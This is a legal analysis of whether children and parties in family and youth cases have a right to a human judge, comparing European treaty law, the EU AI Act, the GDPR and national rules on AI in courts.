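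People can waive many of the guarantees in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example by agreeing to arbitration, but the waiver must be free and unequivocal. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted sports arbitration, because she couldn't have competed professionally without it. A father could make a similar argument if accepting an AI's ruling were the only way to see his son before next year.

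If a machine had decided B's case, her parents could have relied on Article 6 in an English appeal, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to respect the Convention. If they lost, they could have gone to the European Court. They could not have complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, because the UK hasn't accepted individual complaints under the Covenant.

The European Court of Human Rights is slow by a child's standards. In *Strand Lobben v. Norway*, the authorities took a boy into care when he was three weeks old and authorised his adoption when he was three. In 2019 the Court found that Norway had violated the boy's and his mother's right to family life, partly because of how the authorities had reached their decision. By then he was almost eleven, and the judgment didn't undo the adoption.

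### The EU's AI Act

A legislature can require a human judge by statute, so that courts don't have to infer the requirement from an old treaty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to this. The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024), one of the paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves, and the Act's binding list of banned AI practices does not include the use of AI to decide court cases.

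Since February 2025, the EU has banned one use of AI that matters in youth justice, which is predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A court can still use a tool that supports a human assessment based on facts about an actual offence.

Most AI systems for judges come under Annex III of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024), which lists high-risk uses. The annex covers systems that help a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must test them, document them and manage their risks.

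The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires suppliers to design systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. A judge can therefore reject a draft, but the article doesn't oblige her to read it carefully. It gives the child no claim, because the duty concerns how the supplier designs the product.

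Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching a face in camera footage. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article does not require this for a draft order that would take a child from her parents.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the high-risk category begins. A system that reads the submissions, finds the relevant law and drafts the judgment is high-risk. So is one that groups similar cases, searches earlier decisions and suggests passages for the new ruling. The Commission would assess such a system as a whole, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting it into modules that look harmless. The second system resembles Stuttgart's OLGA, although OLGA relies on templates and groups that the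 judges have defined.

Transcription is outside the high-risk category, even if an error in the transcript could affect someone's fundamental rights. Software that searches the evidence and arranges events into a timeline is also outside it, as long as the software doesn't evaluate them. This could leave a large gap in care cases, because a timeline that leaves out a grandmother's help can mislead a judge as badly as a summary can. The supplier would probably avoid the duties for high-risk systems by saying that its tool only organises material.

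The Commission exempts some AI from the high-risk rules if a judge uses it only after forming her own view. For example, software is exempt if it compares a decision she has already written with the file and points out factual questions she seems to have missed, but doesn't suggest the answers.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because the category depends on the supplier's intended use, which doesn't usually include judging. Under the Act, someone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. In principle, a judge who privately asked a chatbot to decide where a child should live could therefore become responsible for its risk management and documentation, though a regulator seems very unlikely to enforce this.

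None of the duties for high-risk court systems applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and public authorities must ensure that systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

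The Act gives people one individual right that could help in a family case. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system, which in a custody case would be the court, for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A mother who lost custody after the judge adopted an AI draft would probably qualify, but one whose judge used only a timeline tool probably would not. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, the right matters only where data protection law doesn't already provide an explanation. The right probably has little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply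 until then.

### National laws and court rules

Virginia has one of the clearest statutes, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025). It requires a judge or other responsible official to make every decision on the detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole of "criminal offenders". Courts may use AI recommendations, and people can challenge them in any way the law already permits.

The statute would be easy to evade. It requires the official to make the decision, but forbids only decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". A judge who takes ten seconds to approve a recommended sentence is still involved. A version of the bill would have required officials to document human oversight, but the final text omits that requirement. The statute also creates no new remedy for a defendant who thinks the judge didn't really decide.

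The Virginia law would not help a child in B's position, since care and custody are not criminal matters. Even its effect on young offenders is uncertain, because Virginia's juvenile courts work under a separate part of the state's code and their findings don't generally count as criminal convictions. A lawyer could therefore argue that a fourteen-year-old before such a court is not a criminal offender. A court might well reject that argument, since it would be strange if the legislature had meant to protect adults from automated sentencing but not children.

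Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 is more strongly worded. It reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. In a care case, a judge could not let software decide whether a mother's account of an injury was believable, even if the judge signed the final order. But the law would not stop an AI summary from influencing how the judge assesses the evidence.

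A French rule from 1978 is narrower than the other laws but stricter in one way. It forbids judges to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The other laws let a judge rely on an AI recommendation as long as she makes the decision. The French rule would forbid her to base a custody ruling on a program's assessment of whether the father was impulsive or caring, however carefully she had reviewed it. It would not stop her from using software to find relevant case law.

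In other countries, the judiciary has made the rules itself. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Judges may use language models as support, but they may not let a model decide a case without their guidance, checks and review, and they remain fully responsible for the result. They can choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped to write it. The resolution also generally bars judges from putting confidential files into private companies' models. Since custody cases in Brazil are confidential by law, this restriction may protect children's privacy more effectively than the rest of the resolution protects their right to a human decision.

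In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy that bars judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. The policy also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person checked the results. Such a record might have shown Judge Opperman whether the acting judge in *FJL v TGO* had used AI, but it would not reveal a judge who used a chatbot on his own phone and didn't record it.

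England and Wales rely on guidance from senior judges, under which judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance isn't a statute and gives the parties no new right. If Judge Hesford had let Copilot decide B's case, the parents would have needed an ordinary ground of appeal, such as an unfair hearing or the judge's failure to exercise her own judgment. Those grounds could be strong, but the parents would first have to learn that Copilot had decided the case.

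All these rules require a human to decide but don't specify how much work the human must do. Tighter wording would only partly solve this, since thorough checking uses up the time that the software saves. Satterthwaite also reports that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, worries that judges may start explaining why they didn't follow the software instead of explaining their decision. None of these laws bans AI drafts in care cases or requires the judge to record a provisional view before opening one, though a parliament could do either if it wanted the human to do more than sign.

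### The right to refuse a fully automated decision

European data protection law instead gives the right to the person affected. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she has the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A court order about where a child lives has such effects. The right concerns human involvement and does not guarantee accuracy, so it differs from the right to a well-calibrated machine decision that Huq proposed as an alternative.

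Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that she explicitly consents to, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, she can still demand that a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under the third, the legislature chooses the safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise automated rulings on parking fines, and perhaps on contact between parents and children, without breaching the article's main rule.

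Care cases face a further obstacle because the GDPR gives special protection to sensitive data, including health data such as the evidence about B's skull fracture. A fully automated decision based on such data needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the person's rights. A government could argue that shorter delays for babies are a substantial public interest, but it would also have to show that the law was proportionate. That would be difficult while courts could reduce delays by appointing more judges.

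Recital 71 of the GDPR contains the most direct statement about children in this area of law. It says that a fully automated decision "should not concern a child". If that sentence were binding, it would come close to giving children a right to a human judge, but it doesn't appear in Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions. Europe's data protection authorities concluded in their guidelines that the recital doesn't create an absolute ban, but they advised organisations not to use the exceptions that allow such decisions for children unless necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. A supporter of automated care rulings would probably rely on that example.

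Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so involving a human is another way to avoid it. The authorities' guidelines require that involvement to be meaningful, which means that someone with the power and competence to change the decision has considered the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this exception further. It held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if a lender then relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to give her a loan. If the same reasoning applied to a family court, a company that calculated a child's risk score might breach Article 22 when the judge relied heavily on it, even though the judge signed the order.

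Enforcement against courts is weak. Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial role, because letting an official investigate a judge's reasoning would threaten judicial independence. A child's complaint about an automated ruling would therefore go to other judges. National law may also restrict the right to protect court proceedings. In criminal cases, a separate EU directive forbids fully automated decisions that harm the suspect unless a law authorises them and lets the suspect obtain human intervention.

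B would have less protection than a child in the EU. In 2025 the UK Parliament replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow fully automated decisions if the person can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, so they would apply to a decision based on B's medical evidence. They might not apply to a dispute over which school a healthy child should attend.

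### A machine first, then a human

A weaker version of the right lets software rule and allows the losing side to appeal to a judge. Reports in 2019 described an Estonian "robot judge" that would have worked this way for claims of up to €7,000, but Estonia's justice ministry denied in February 2022 that it had any such project. The ministry did want to automate steps in the procedure for undisputed debts, where a creditor applies online and the court orders payment unless the debtor objects. Some Estonian parents can use the same kind of procedure to claim child maintenance. If the other parent disputes the claim, it moves to an ordinary court, and the human judge becomes important.

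The European Convention may allow a system like the one in the reports. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted that a body that is not an independent tribunal can decide a case first, provided that people can then go to a court with power to re-examine the facts and the law. The Court developed this rule for bodies such as professional disciplinary panels. In 1984 it refused to extend the rule to an ordinary criminal court, and held that the first trial must be fair as well. This stricter requirement would probably apply to a machine in a youth court. Whether it would apply to a machine in a family court is less clear, because family cases are civil but start in an ordinary court.

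English family appeals would not meet the condition without reform. Parents usually need permission to appeal and normally have 21 days to ask for it. The appeal court generally reviews the first decision for serious mistakes without hearing the evidence again. This makes sense when a judge has spent five days listening to the witnesses. If software had decided from the file, nobody would have listened to the witnesses, and a review would leave the parents without a human hearing. The law would have to give parents a full rehearing on request, and probably keep the child where she was until the rehearing ended. Most parents facing an adoption would then ask for one, and the software would save very little time.

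A German rule for government agencies suggests a more workable limit. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. People can then object or go to court. A similar rule for family courts could let software calculate maintenance from the parents' incomes and a fixed table, but it would not let software apply the best interests standard, which is almost entirely discretionary.

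Satterthwaite is cautious about automating even small claims, because the claimant may badly need the money. The same is true of child maintenance. A mother owed €300 a month may depend on it for food, and may also be the parent less able to spend an evening preparing an appeal.

### A machine by consent

The weakest form of the right makes a human judge the default and lets the parties choose a machine. Vos would accept this if the consent were fully informed. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that organises out-of-court rulings, introduced the best-known "AI arbitrator", which handles construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The association developed it using past awards by its human arbitrators. Both sides must agree to use it, and they can check its summary of their claims before it drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and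 issues the award, so the parties consent only to the software's help in preparing it. A human also makes the final decision under the court rules in Brazil and Virginia.

France has made a similar arrangement compulsory for online mediation and arbitration services. Since 2019, these services may not rely solely on automated processing of personal data, and users cannot agree to do without a human. A service that uses any such processing must inform the people involved and get their express consent.

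England has gone further for very minor offences. A 2022 Act allows fully automatic convictions for some offences that carry no prison sentence. The government's first candidates were fare-dodging and unlicensed fishing. The defendant pleads guilty online, chooses the automatic process and receives a fixed penalty, and no magistrate takes part. The system needs no AI, since the plea settles the facts and the law fixes the penalty. Only adults can use it, so a human must still decide the case of a seventeen-year-old who travels without a train ticket. This is one of the few rules that give young people a human decision-maker because of their age.

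Consent is much less useful in family law. The French civil code forbids arbitration about a person's legal status or about divorce, and Quebec's forbids it in family matters. English parents can arbitrate many disputes about their children, but under the Children Act only a court can make a care order. So B's parents and the council could not have agreed to let software decide whether to place her in care, even with her guardian's consent, unless Parliament changed the law.

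The European Union treats AI in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk when the result has legal effects for the parties, so a company that offered parents an AI arbitrator could be regulated even if the case never went to court. An app that only suggested a weekly schedule, which both parents were free to ignore, would probably have no such effects. The parents might still follow the suggestion if they believed a court would order the same schedule.

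### Comparing the five forms

The table compares the forms as the law now stands or, for the implied right, as its supporters understand it.

| Form | Who holds the right | Can they waive it? | Remedy | Can a judge use an AI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied in fair-trial treaties | Each party, and probably a child whose rights the court is deciding | Often, if the waiver is free and clear | Appeal, then an international court or committee | Probably, if she really decides |
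| Human makes the final decision | Usually nobody, because the duty falls on judges or suppliers | No | Ordinary appeal, discipline, or penalties for suppliers | Yes, in most places |
| No fully automated decision | The person affected | Yes, by explicit consent | Human intervention, or a claim in court | Yes, if her own part is meaningful |
| Machine first, then a human | Whoever is entitled to appeal | Yes, by not appealing | A new decision by a human | The machine has already ruled |
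| Machine by consent | Each party | Yes, by agreeing to the machine | Refusal beforehand, and limited review afterwards | Yes, if both sides agree |

The second form is the most common in recent law and protects people who wouldn't know to claim a right, such as small children. But it also gives a child the least to enforce. A right under Article 22 belongs to the child personally, though one explicit consent can remove it. A legislature could combine the two forms by forbidding courts to let a machine decide and allowing anyone affected to have the order cancelled if a court did so.

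### Where children appear in the rules

Both fair-trial treaties mention young people, but mainly to let courts exclude the public or keep judgments private for their sake. The Covenant also requires procedures for young defendants to take account of their age and the value of rehabilitating them. A lawyer could argue that only a person can weigh these things. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child came close to suggesting this when it asked for in-person contact in youth cases.

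Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, suppliers of high-risk systems must consider whether their product is likely to harm people under 18. A supplier of drafting software for family courts could hardly rule this out, so it would have to address the risk. It could do that by improving the software, since the article doesn't require a human judge to decide the case. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, requires states to take account of children's particular needs and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't specify who should decide their cases either.

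Virginia's statute and the Italian provision on judges don't mention children. Recital 71 of the GDPR does, but it isn't binding. The English rule on automatic convictions matters mainly to teenagers accused of trivial offences. A child who wanted to rely on any of the provisions on AI or automated decisions would usually need an adult to act for her, and none of them specifies who that should be.
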